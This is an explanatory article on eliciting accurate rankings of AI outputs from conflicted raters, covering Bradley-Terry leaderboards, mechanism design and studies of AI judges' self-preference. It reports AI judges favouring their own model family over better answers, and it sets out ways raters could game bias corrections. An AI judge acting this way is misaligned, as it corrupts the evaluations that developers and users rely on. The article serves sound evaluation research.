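# Eliciting accurate rankings of AI outputs from raters with conflicts of interest

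## The problem and the concepts it needs

Developers of artificial intelligence systems often need to know which of several outputs is best. A test suite can check a program, but no comparable test exists for a legal memo, a slide deck or a piece of advice. Developers therefore rely on raters (people or other AI models) to compare such outputs and put them in order. Many raters have a tie to one of the systems under comparison, which gives them a reason to rank that system too high or a rival too low. Getting the *correct ranking*, the order of the outputs by actual quality, from such raters is partly a problem in statistics and partly one in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to design rules for people who act in their own interest.

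Economists worked out most of the relevant theory for juries, scholarships and competitions among peers, but the conflicts of interest described below come from AI evaluation.

### What the rankings are for

One use of rankings is to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The developer then trains the language model to score well with the reward model, so if raters consistently rank a kind of answer too high, the language model learns to give that kind of answer. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan) treats the collection of these comparisons as a mechanism-design problem because low-effort or dishonest reports can undermine the feedback and the alignment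 that depends on it.

Leaderboards are the most visible use of such rankings. On Arena (formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena), users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that people use these rankings to choose models, make purchases for organisations and decide which labs to invest in. Developers therefore have good reason to care where their models rank.

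People also use rankings to pick one answer out of several. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) improved GPT-5's results partly by sampling four candidates and having a GPT-5 judge choose among them. All four came from GPT-5, so the judge wasn't comparing its own model's work with a rival's, as it would be if the candidates came from several labs' models.

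### How a rater comes to have a stake

An *affiliated rater* is one that gains when a particular system ranks higher, regardless of that system's quality. The clearest case is a lab employee who compares the lab's output with a competitor's. The technical report *Command A* (2025) describes a comparison run by the model's developer, Cohere. Its annotators wrote about 800 prompts, then compared Command A's answers with those of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, DeepSeek V3 and two Llama models. About 65 annotators contributed to a full run. Cohere does not say in its account of the exercise whether they were employees, but they did not consistently favor Command A, preferring it in only 30.7% of the reasoning comparisons against GPT-4.5.

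Google has done something similar with contractors. According to The Decoder's *Google pits its Gemini AI against Anthropic's Claude in internal benchmarking tests*, which draws on documents TechCrunch obtained, contractors had up to 30 minutes per prompt to decide whether Gemini or Claude had answered better. Such comparisons usually hide the maker's name as a safeguard, but Digital Watch's *Google tests Gemini AI against Anthropic’s Claude* reports that some outputs identified the model as Claude. Neither article contains evidence that the contractors skewed their ratings.

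Researchers can also have a stake in the success of a method. In *DeepResearchGym* (2025), an evaluation environment for AI research assistants, all seven human raters were co-authors of the study. They didn't know which system had written which report. But the study used their rankings to validate its own automatic judge, so they had more of an interest in agreeing with that judge than in any one system winning.

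AI judges can have another kind of tie to the outputs they rank. Evaluators now use language models to rank language models, and the strongest judges come from the labs that top the rankings. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes an earlier version of GDPval-AA, a test run by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, in which Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge, though OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked first. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now specifies a panel of judges for that test. For the pairwise part of another test, AA-Briefcase, the firm draws one of three judges for each comparison (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash). It says it does this to reduce bias towards submissions from the judge's own model family. Its Code2Video-AA test still has a single judge, Gemini 4 Argon.

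A panel like this spreads bias across its judges but doesn't remove it. When a Claude model is compared with a GPT model, a third of the verdicts come from a judge in each model's family and a third from an outsider, so equally strong biases cancel. When a Claude model is compared with a DeepSeek model, a third of the verdicts still come from a judge in Claude's family, but none come from DeepSeek's. How much this imbalance matters depends on the size of *self-preference*, an AI judge's tendency to favour its own or its family's outputs beyond what their quality warrants. Researchers have tried to measure this tendency.

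Raters can also have a financial conflict of interest. For GDPval, OpenAI recruited and paid the professionals who ranked its models against Anthropic's, Google's and xAI's. Some of the experts who wrote the tasks had worked for Google, Meta or Microsoft. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, so OpenAI's financial interest did not decide that result. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the outputs' style. They acknowledge that experts may have guessed which company made each model, because OpenAI's outputs contained many em dashes, Claude's often used the first person, and Grok's occasionally mentioned Grok by name.

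Whoever runs the ranking can also have a financial conflict of interest. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue and that every major lab uses the leaderboard. Surge AI, which supplies raters for blind comparisons, promises "evaluations a lab can stand behind publicly", and its client is one of the labs being compared. These financial ties do not prove that any ranking is dishonest.

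### From votes to an order

Most leaderboards of this kind turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each system i a score θi for its quality, and assumes that the chance of i winning a comparison with j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θi − θj)))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. The evaluator does not observe the scores, and so finds the scores that would have made the actual votes most probable, then sorts the systems by score.

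If an output wins 60% of honest comparisons with its rival, its fitted score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and it ranks first. If a fifth of the votes instead come from raters who always vote against it, it wins only 60% of the remaining four fifths, which is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of all votes. The fitted difference becomes ln(0.48/0.52), or about −0.08, and the output ranks below its rival.

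Collecting more votes makes this worse. With 100 votes, the standard error of the win rate is about five percentage points, so an evaluator who sees 48% would reasonably call it a tie. With 10,000 votes, the standard error is half a point, so 48% is four standard errors below an even split and the evaluator would be confident in the wrong order.

To reverse the ranking of two outputs, hostile votes must make up more than 1 − 1/(2p) of the total, where p is the better output's win rate among honest votes. If p is 60%, that is one vote in six. Margins on real leaderboards are smaller. Hays and colleagues report that the first-ranked model on Arena won only 58% of its comparisons with the twentieth, a result that about 14% of votes could reverse. For models next to each other in the table, where the better one might win 51% of the time, 2% is enough. Command A's win rate against GPT-4o on general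 prompts was 50.4%, so close that one biased rater could have decided which model came out ahead. If one of the 65 annotators, casting an equal share of the votes, had picked Command A every time, its win rate among the other 64 would have been 49.6%. Nothing suggests that this happened, and with 350 prompts, chance alone could move the figure by more.

The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes a more extreme case. Researchers at MIT and IBM searched 57,477 Arena votes for the most influential ones and found that deleting two of them changed which model ranked first. In both votes, the leader had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. This is a worst case, because the researchers could see the whole dataset when choosing which votes to delete, and the top two models were both versions of GPT-4. Still, unlike random error, a rater with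 a stake in the ranking can deliberately target a close race.

### Stakes, tastes and carelessness

Raters also disagree for reasons unrelated to conflicts of interest. In GDPval, two experts from the same occupation agreed on 71% of comparisons. Claude's documents tended to look better and GPT-5's tended to be more accurate, and two honest accountants can differ in taste about how much each quality matters. Other raters are careless, and skim or click whichever answer comes first.

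The three affect the count differently. In the earlier example, an output wins 60% of honest comparisons, and a fifth of the votes come from hostile raters. If that fifth come instead from people tossing a coin, the output wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 58%. Its lead shrinks, but the order holds, and it would hold with any number of coin-tossers as long as some attentive raters remained and the evaluator gathered enough votes. If that fifth come from raters who sincerely prefer the rival's style every time, the output wins 48%, the same as with hostile raters, so an evaluator who sees only the totals cannot distinguish sincere preference from hostility.

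A thought experiment can distinguish a rater acting on a stake from one acting on taste or voting carelessly. It keeps the text of both outputs fixed and swaps their makers. A rater acting on a stake changes its vote if it knows who made each output, while one acting on taste votes as before. A careless rater's vote has little to do with the text in either case. Taste, unlike a stake or carelessness, also raises the question of whether there is a single correct ranking to recover. The theory of mechanisms for conflicted raters mostly assumes that there is.

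Real cases mix the three. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested people who checked labels proposed by an AI system. The checkers showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which saved them work, and those with a warmer view of AI let more mistakes through. None of them stood to gain from a particular system's success. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) considers firms that sell training data to labs and also run leaderboards on which those labs' models compete. It simulates the most benign version, in which two such firms act in good faith and leak nothing about their tests. The same annotators write the training examples and later judge the models, so a client's model may have learned habits that its judges like. The annotators' taste therefore favours the paying client, even though only the firm has a stake.

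Honest error and favouritism in an evaluator need different remedies. Artificial Analysis fits its AA-Briefcase ratings with Crowd-BT, a variant of Bradley-Terry that adds a term for the quality of the annotator. That term allows for noise, but it does not correct for a judge that is reliable on every pair except those involving its own model family. Manyika and colleagues also model effort and truthfulness as separate parts of an annotator's decision. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022), a survey of contests in which the competitors judge one another, likewise distinguishes honest error from favouritism, and reports that experiments and field studies find plenty of both. Its evidence concerns people competing for promotions, loans and prizes, not raters of AI outputs.

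### Why not leave the affiliated raters out?

Excluding raters with conflicts of interest is probably the right approach where good neutral raters are plentiful, but often they are scarce. GDPval's experts had 14 years of experience on average, and each comparison took them more than an hour. With nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, evaluating one model takes roughly 2,000 hours of skilled work. Arena's co-founder Ion Stoica has said that nearly all the experts his team asked to evaluate models declined for lack of time, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설* ("The paradox of AI evaluation"), an article its publisher produced with the help of AI. People who know the leading systems well have often worked for the labs that built them. The overlap is even closer among AI judges. Banning judges from model families that are being ranked would remove all three members of the AA-Briefcase panel.

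Excluding raters also discards good information, since an engineer at one lab may be an excellent and disinterested judge of two other labs' systems. Excluding raters only from comparisons that involve their own system would keep those judgments, but this compromise does not work under Bradley-Terry.

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, are compared in pairs, with 100 votes on each pair. Honest voting gives B 52 wins over A and 62 over C, and gives A 60 wins over C. When every pair gets equally many votes, the Bradley-Terry order is the order of total wins, so B leads with 114, followed by A with 108 and C with 78. Now suppose A's staff abstain whenever A is in the comparison, but cast 20 of the 100 votes on B against C, all of them for C. B's wins over C fall from 62 to about 50, its total drops to about 102, and A takes first place even though its staff never voted on it. Olckers and Walsh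 open their survey with the same tactic in a workplace prize, where a competitor improves his chances by withholding a nomination from his closest rival. They cite evidence that employees mark down their coworkers when a promotion is at stake.

### Writing better rules: an example with three labs

If abstention is not enough, the designer of a ranking can change the rules that produce it. These rules, called a *mechanism* or protocol, determine what each rater may report, in what order, and which ranking results from the reports. The terms for judging mechanisms come from game theory, and a small invented example can introduce them.

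Labs A, B and C each send one rater to an outside designer. The raters know that the correct ranking of the labs' systems is A, B, C, but the designer does not. Each rater cares first about the place of its own lab's system. If two rankings put that system in the same place, the rater prefers the one with the other two systems in the correct order. In that sense, the rater is *neutral* for that pair.

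The designer asks A's rater to compare systems B and C, B's rater to compare A and C, and C's rater to compare A and B. The raters answer at the same time and in secret. If their answers are consistent, the designer publishes the order they imply. If the answers form a cycle (such as A over B, B over C, C over A), the designer publishes nothing, which every lab likes less than second place.

Suppose all three raters tell the truth. A's rater could lie and rank C over B, but A would be first anyway, and the other two would be in the wrong order. C's rater could lie and rank B over A, but C would still be last. B's rater could lie and rank C over A, but then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so B loses its second place. The truthful reports are therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of reports from which no rater gains by deviating alone.

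In each of the seven other combinations of answers, at least one rater would do better by changing its answer. Telling the truth is therefore the only equilibrium (leaving aside raters who choose at random), and by symmetry the same holds whichever order is correct. Such rules *implement* the correct ranking, meaning that every equilibrium produces it. The definition covers every equilibrium because, if a dishonest one also existed, the designer couldn't be sure that the raters would settle on the honest one.

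A stronger property would be for truth to be a *dominant strategy*, a report that is best for a rater whatever the others report. Truth is not dominant here. Suppose B's rater lies and puts C over A, while A's rater truthfully puts B over C. If C's rater truthfully puts A over B, the three answers form a cycle and no ranking is published. If it lies, the published order is B, C, A, and C comes second. C's rater does better by lying in this case, so its best answer depends on what the other two report. Truth would be dominant if the designer needed only the order of A and B and asked only C's rater for it.

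Suppose the designer keeps the same questions but has the raters answer aloud in turn, first A's, then B's, then C's. We can predict their answers by *backward induction*, which means working out the last move first, then the move before it, and so on to the start. If C's rater hears "B over C" and then "C over A", it will lie, for the reason just given, and the order will be B, C, A. B's rater can foresee this, so once A's rater has truthfully said "B over C", B's rater can take first place by falsely saying "C over A". A's rater foresees that an honest answer would therefore drop A to last, so it lies and says "C over B". After that, B is last whatever its rater answers, so B's rater truthfully puts A over C, C's rater truthfully puts A over B, and the designer publishes the wrong ranking, A, C, B. Rules for answering in turn can work, but they need more careful construction than this.

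That chain of foresight depends on what the raters know about one another. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that they know that, and so on. The analysis above assumes that the correct ranking is common knowledge among the raters, which is a strong assumption about people who agree 71% of the time. Suppose that C's rater has only a *signal*, private evidence that may be mistaken, and wrongly believes that B is better than A. The rater reports this in good faith, and if the others are truthful, the designer publishes B, A, C. Most of the peer mechanisms in Olckers and Walsh's table allow participants to hold their own subjective views, but a minority, including Pablo Amorós's mechanisms for full rankings, assume common information.

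A fact is *verifiable* if the designer can check it directly. The quality of the outputs is not verifiable, which is why the designer needs raters. The rules above also require the designer to know each rater's interests, which are only partly verifiable. An employment contract is easy to check, but a private shareholding or a grudge is much harder. Suppose that B is an *enemy* of A's rater, meaning a system that the rater wants ranked low regardless of its quality. The rater then answers "C over B" and the designer publishes A, C, B. The pair B and C no longer has a neutral rater, so the panel violates a condition called minimal impartiality.

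These concepts all assume that raters choose their reports based on how they will affect the result. A lab's employee fits that assumption well enough. An AI judge biased towards prose from its own model family may not, since it might give the same verdict under any rules. If so, better rules would not help, and an evaluator would have to measure the bias and correct for it.

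## Measuring a rater's bias towards its own system and correcting for it

If an evaluator knows how much a rater favors its own system, it can subtract that bias and keep the rest of the rater's judgment. Researchers have tried this on AI judges, which can rate thousands of pairs under controlled conditions. The bias is hard to measure because a judge that picks its own answer 70% of the time may be biased, or it may have written the better answer 70% of the time.

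### Tasks with checkable answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the two explanations by using tasks with known answers: 500 maths problems, multiple-choice questions from the general knowledge test MMLU, and short programming tasks with test cases. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, ranging from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The judges did not see the models' names. They judged each pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, and if a judge picked a different winner each time, the result counted as a tie.

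Models that were better at the tasks voted for themselves more often, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three tasks. Much of this self-preference was justified. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.57% of the time when it picked its own answer.

That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a judge that always votes for itself can also score well. If its own answer is correct in 95 out of 100 such cases, it will be right 95% of the time without reading anything. Cases in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the rival's is right are more revealing. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on MMLU. Stronger models did this more often than weaker ones, although they had fewer wrong answers.

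Even the 86% may not reflect a preference for the model's own answers. A model that got a problem wrong is probably a poor judge of that problem, and it might find the same mistake convincing if another model had made it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) tested this on questions that the judge had got wrong. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer and kept the rival's correct answer. They then compared how likely the judge was to vote for the wrong answer in each case, and counted only the difference as self-preference.

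Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong maths answers a 54.1% chance of winning, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 32.9%, which isn't evidence of bias towards itself because it gave other models' wrong answers almost five points more. Qwen's 54.1% isn't comparable with Chen's 86%, because Roytburg and colleagues used the probability of each vote and Chen and colleagues used final verdicts.

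Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On average, the judge's uncertainty about hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured.

On average a tenth of the bias remained, but the amount varied widely between judges. For some, the corrected self-preference was negative. GPT-4, judging news summaries, was about 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. Llama-3.3-70B still had a self-preference of 23.3 points on MMLU, and Gemma 2 9B had one of 22.9 points on open-ended instructions. More of the bias tended to remain in larger judges, which is a problem for evaluators who choose the strongest available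 model as judge. However, the samples for the strongest judges are small because those models make few errors. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference of 20 points in maths is based on only 20 wrong answers.

The baseline also depends on the substitutes. Another model's wrong answer may be less convincing than the judge's own, and if the other model belongs to the judge's family, the subtraction also removes any bias towards that family. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their substitutes had similar success rates overall (a correlation of 0.85), and that using only substitutes with the same wrong answer gave consistent results, though with more statistical noise.

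The two studies differ on whether reasoning step by step before the verdict makes judges favor their own answers less, so an evaluator shouldn't count on this remedy. Chen and colleagues found that judges who reasoned this way voted for their own wrong answers less often. Against the stricter baseline, Roytburg and colleagues found that it helped inconsistently and that some Qwen judges became more self-preferring.

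### When there is no answer key

Most outputs that need raters have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses a "gold" score to stand in for true quality. It defines bias as the judge's score for its own answer minus this gold score.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*) instead looked for pairs of equally good answers. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer from 0 to 10, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. For each of 20 judges, they measured how often it chose its own answer from such a pair, and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that did not include its answers. The 0.25-point margin is rather narrow, because the two scorers differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the *same* answer, so some of the "equal" pairs were probably unequal.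 Human experts who sorted close cases by quality agreed with the automatic sorting 79.8% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing only the prompt. They asked judges to compare answers one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict, which lowered it by 31.5% on average.

### Bias towards a model family

On a leaderboard, a judge often rates answers from other models in its family as well as its own. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured bias towards these relatives in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. One judge from each family rated every pairing of the four families' answers on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. Each family's answers came from a smaller or larger model than its judge, so no judge rated its own text.

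Awuni and colleagues measured a judge's bias towards its own family by comparing its votes with other judges' votes on the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62% of its votes in the comparisons they took part in, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%, so the Qwen judge's extra support for Qwen was 7.6 points. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for the other families, which averaged 46%, gives a larger gap of 16 points, but that gap partly reflects the fact that the other judges also favored Qwen's answers.

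| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Naive bias (points) | Corrected bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 6 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 0 | 7.6 |

The Yi judge best shows why the corrected measure is needed. It gave Yi's answers about as much support as it gave everyone else's, so it looked impartial on the naive measure, but the other judges rated Yi's answers much lower. Across the four families, the naive measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' Bradley-Terry scores, so it was nearly a measure of quality.

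The corrected bias averages 6.7 points. Part of this comes from the other judges, who lower the outside average by favouring their own families over the one being scored. If all four judges lean equally, each adds 5 points to its own family's score, and the other 1.7 points come from its competitors' judges. A bias of 6.7 points can still matter. Awuni and colleagues compared it with the gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic leaderboard, and eight of the nine gaps were smaller.

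Awuni and colleagues tested whether the judges had noticed real merits in answers by models from their own family that the other judges missed. They added to the statistical analysis the verdicts of human annotators who did not know which model had written each answer. This barely changed the family effect (its coefficient went from 0.370 to 0.382), which is evidence against that explanation. The evidence is not strong, because the two annotators they retained agreed on only 66.5% of the items.

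These judges were small by current standards, but *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, extends the finding to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, judges were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family. In *Play Favorites* (2025), however, only some judges favored themselves: the GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own outputs higher scores than quality warranted, two weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs too low.

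### What this says about people

None of these studies tested people with a stake in the result. Awuni and colleagues used their human annotators only to check quality, but their design would also work for such people. An evaluator would ask a lab's employees and some outsiders to judge the same pairs, then compare how much each group favors the lab's system.

A win rate is weak evidence about a rater's bias unless outsiders have compared the same outputs. Cohere's annotators preferred its model Command A to GPT-4.5 in only 30.7% of reasoning comparisons, but they would still have been biased by almost six percentage points if outsiders had preferred it in 25%. In judged sports, judges from several countries score the same performance, so a statistician can compare a skater's mark from a compatriot with the marks from the rest of the panel.

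We can't reliably estimate how biased employees are from how biased AI judges are. An AI judge's bias comes largely from its training, whereas an employee's may depend on how much a particular ranking would benefit their employer at the time.

### Hiding who wrote what

The simplest correction is to remove the makers' names from the outputs. This works best against raters who need the names to favour a maker, but it helps even when some raters can guess them. In the earlier example, an output that won 60% of honest votes lost because a fifth of the panel was hostile. With names hidden, the hostile raters have to guess which output to vote against. The better output ties if they guess correctly 90% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50%) and wins if they guess correctly less often.

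Closer contests are easier to reverse. If the better output wins only 51% of honest votes, hostile raters can reverse the result by correctly guessing who made the outputs just over 54% of the time. GDPval's experts could have guessed who made some outputs from their style, and might well have reached that rate had they wanted to.

Hiding names reduces bias much less when the judges are AIs. The judges in Chen's study never saw names but still voted for their own wrong answers. Awuni and colleagues offer a likely reason. They measured how predictable each answer was to each judge, and found that the average word fragment was about twice as probable in an answer from a related model as in one from another family. When they controlled for predictability, the family effect fell by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes the bias, but if it does, a judge can favour its family without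 recognising which model wrote an answer.

An evaluator could rewrite all outputs in a common style before showing them to raters. This removes some clues about which system produced each output, but it may also remove qualities the raters should judge, such as the wording of a legal memo or the design of a slide deck.

### Dropping judgments of one's own family

A stricter rule discards every verdict in which a judge compares a model from its own family with one from another. In the AA-Briefcase panel, this would leave the GPT and Gemini judges for a comparison between Claude and DeepSeek, but only the Gemini judge for a comparison between Claude and GPT.

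Dropping the judgments that involve a rater's own system can discard much of the data. In Awuni's panel, half of the 4,656 judgments (after merging the two orders) involved the judge's own family. Awuni and colleagues report that dropping them all left the families' quality scores unchanged to four decimal places. I would expect little change in a panel where each family has exactly one judge, since the biases mostly cancel. But agreement to four decimals is suspicious, because discarding half the data should move the estimates a little by chance.

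Dropping can matter more when the panel is unbalanced. The same study found that changing the make-up of a panel balanced across families reversed or otherwise altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. The rule also doesn't stop A's staff from voting against A's closest rival in other comparisons, the tactic described earlier.

### Estimating the bias: the OSCAR model

Instead of discarding the biased votes, an evaluator can estimate the bias and quality together. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, do this by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose judge k sees system A's answer first and system B's second, and let p be the chance that A wins, counting a tie as half a win. The model sets the log-odds of A winning to

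ln(p/(1 − p)) = γk(sA − sB) + βpos,k + βlen,k·L + βfam,k·F

The first term contains the quality scores, sA and sB, and the judge's *sensitivity* γk, which measures how strongly its votes respond to a difference in quality. The second is the judge's preference for the answer it sees first. The third contains L, which compares the lengths of the answers. The last contains F, which is 1 if only A comes from the judge's family, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise.

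The evaluator finds the values that best predict all the votes, then ranks the systems by their quality scores alone. If A and B are equally good and a judge from A's family has a family coefficient of 0.4, that judge will choose A about 60% of the time, while an outside judge will choose A half the time. With enough votes from both, the fitted model assigns the difference to the family term and gives A and B equal quality scores.

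Each judge has several terms of its own because a model that gives it only a sensitivity can misclassify bias as unreliability, as Liu and colleagues show. If a judge chooses the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, leaving out a position term reduces its estimated sensitivity to about 36% of the true value, even if the evaluator shows every pair in both orders. The evaluator might then drop a judge that is quite good at recognising quality.

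Liu and colleagues tested the model on 9,706 judgments by 20 AI judges, which compared six systems' responses to the 80 conversational prompts in MT-Bench. The basic model ranked claude-v1 first, while OSCAR ranked GPT-4 first and matched the full ranking that Liu and colleagues derived from 1,689 human votes.

This result supports the position term but is little evidence for or against the family term, because a version with only the position term produced the same order. That version also reduced log loss, a measure of error in predicting new votes, from 0.5206 to 0.4366. Adding only the family term reduced it to 0.5202, and the full model reached 0.4363. However, these figures do not show that family bias was negligible. If the quality scores already reflect the judges' favouritism, the basic model can predict biased votes well and still rank the systems wrongly.

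The simulations test the family correction more directly, because the true ranking is known. Liu and colleagues generated votes by five judges on eight systems, with position, length and family biases built in. With 10,000 votes, OSCAR identified the best system in 96 of 100 runs. Correcting only for length, the single correction that best recovered the ranking, identified it in 12. Without any bias terms, more data made the confidence intervals less reliable. The share of 95% intervals that contained the true value fell from 55.3% with 1,000 votes to 36.3% with 10,000, whereas about 95% of OSCAR's intervals contained it. However, the simulated biases had the same mathematical form as OSCAR's terms, so these results show only that the method works if its assumptions hold.

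### When bias looks exactly like quality

Sometimes no amount of data can separate a family effect from real quality. Liu and colleagues prove this for the case in which all the systems and all the judges belong to just two families. They give a small example with one system and one judge from each family. Both judges split their votes evenly, and two explanations fit equally well:

- The systems are equally good and both judges are fair.
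- System 1 is better by one point on the log-odds scale, its own family's judge undervalues it by one point, and the other judge favours system 2 by one point.

In the second case, a fair judge would choose system 1 about 73% of the time. The votes are the same in both cases, so the evaluator can't use them to tell which one is true. Assuming that both judges favour their own families equally would rule out the second case, but this is risky because the corrected biases in Awuni's study ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

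In the model, a judge from a third family solves the problem, because its vote would be 50% in one case and 73% in the other. The solution depends on that judge being neutral. If a developer trained it on one family's outputs, it may be biased towards them, and OSCAR would count that bias as quality.

The situation is worse with a single judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers any fixed feature of an item that a judge may like, such as an elaborate style. Let xi be 1 if item i has the feature and 0 otherwise, let θi be the item's quality, and let c be the judge's liking for the feature. Comparisons reveal only the sum θi + c·xi, so if the evaluator raises the quality of every item with the feature by one point and lowers c by one point, all the predicted votes stay the same. In 48 sets of real judgments, Xu and colleagues confirmed that shifting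 the values in this way made no difference to the fit, and that 26 times as many comparisons didn't help.

They studied style, but the proof also applies to membership of the judge's family, since that is a fixed feature of each system. Software will still print an estimate of c, because standard methods add a *prior*, an assumption about which values are plausible. The usual prior in effect assumes that quality is unrelated to the feature. Xu and colleagues found that the correction helped only when the two were weakly correlated, and that it began to do harm at correlations between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setting. This is a serious problem for families, because a leading lab's models are often better than average, and the correction would then remove some of their real advantage.

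The evaluator therefore needs information from outside the comparisons. Xu and colleagues suggest obtaining trusted quality labels for a few items and applying a correction only if it improves agreement with those labels. With at least ten labels, this test never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 decisions, though they claim only that the true error rate is at most 6%. Their other solution is to show the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, so that the feature varies but quality does not.

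An evaluator could adapt this second idea for human raters by showing different people the same output under different makers' names. This would turn the thought experiment about swapping makers into a real test, though it would measure only the effect of the name, not that of a familiar style.

### HybridRater

Some evaluations ask judges for scores as well as comparisons. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, propose a model called HybridRater that uses both. For comparisons, the log-odds that judge r prefers A to B are

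θA − θB + γ + λA,r − λB,r

where θ is a system's ability, γ is the position bias, and λA,r is judge r's affinity for system A. On MT-Bench they also included the length of the answers and differences between judges in position bias. For scores, the probability that system n receives score k from judge r on prompt p is proportional to

exp(Σ (θn − δp − αr − τm)), summed over m = 1, …, k

Here δp is the difficulty of the prompt, αr is the judge's severity, and the thresholds τm let the steps between scores differ in size. A strict judge's 6 can therefore count for as much as a lenient judge's 8. Katoch and colleagues fit both parts at once by raising the likelihood of the comparisons to the power ω and that of the scores to the power 1 − ω, and multiplying them. They set ω to 0.5.

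Katoch and colleagues fitted the model to GPT-4's judgments on MT-Bench and estimated a family affinity of 0.411, enough to turn an even contest into a 60–40 one. There are several reasons to doubt this estimate. They give no confidence interval for it. They describe the position bias as confirmed too, but its reported interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero. The correction also moved affiliated models up, whereas removing favouritism should by itself move them down. They attribute the shifts to the tournament's design, such as how often each model appeared second, but don't show how much each term contributed.

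If GPT-4 supplied all the judgments, there is also an identification problem, because its comparisons alone cannot separate affinity from ability. Adding its scores would help only if they were free of the same affinity, which the printed formula assumes by giving scores no affinity term. If GPT-4 did supply both, 0.411 measures how much more it favours related models when comparing answers than when scoring them, rather than its self-preference.

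In simulations with 30 systems, six ways of scheduling comparisons and three mixtures of scores and comparisons, HybridRater needed fewer judgments to recover the true ranking than simple win rates or average scores did in almost all settings. Its advantage was largest when some systems appeared much more often than others, as they do on real leaderboards. Katoch and colleagues did not test it against other models that correct for bias, so the simulations are better evidence for correcting for bias in general than for this particular model.

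### A bias that changes, and a rater that knows the formula

OSCAR gives each judge one family coefficient, which applies to every prompt and every opponent. Measurements suggest that a judge's actual bias varies. In Roytburg and colleagues' results, Llama-3.3-70B had a self-preference of 23.3 points on MMLU and −3.8 points in maths. A single coefficient for both would correct too little on MMLU and too much in maths. *Play Favorites* also contains evidence that a judge's self-bias can differ between the qualities it scores. Evaluators can fit a separate coefficient for each task, but each is then estimated from fewer votes, and they have to refit them all whenever a new version of the judge appears.

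A lab employee who knows the correction formula can adjust their ratings in response, whereas instability in an AI judge's bias is unlikely to have that cause. None of the studies above tested whether employees do this, but the formulas show what they could gain by it.

Suppose an evaluator has estimated from past votes that A's rater inflates A's log-odds by 0.4, and now subtracts 0.4 from every result. If A and B are equally good and the rater votes honestly, the correction turns a 50% win rate into 40%. The rater has to exaggerate in A's favor to have an honest opinion counted correctly. A rater who expects the calibration can gain more by voting *against* A while the evaluator is measuring the bias. If the evaluator concludes that the rater undervalues A by 0.4, it will later turn the rater's 50% into 60%.

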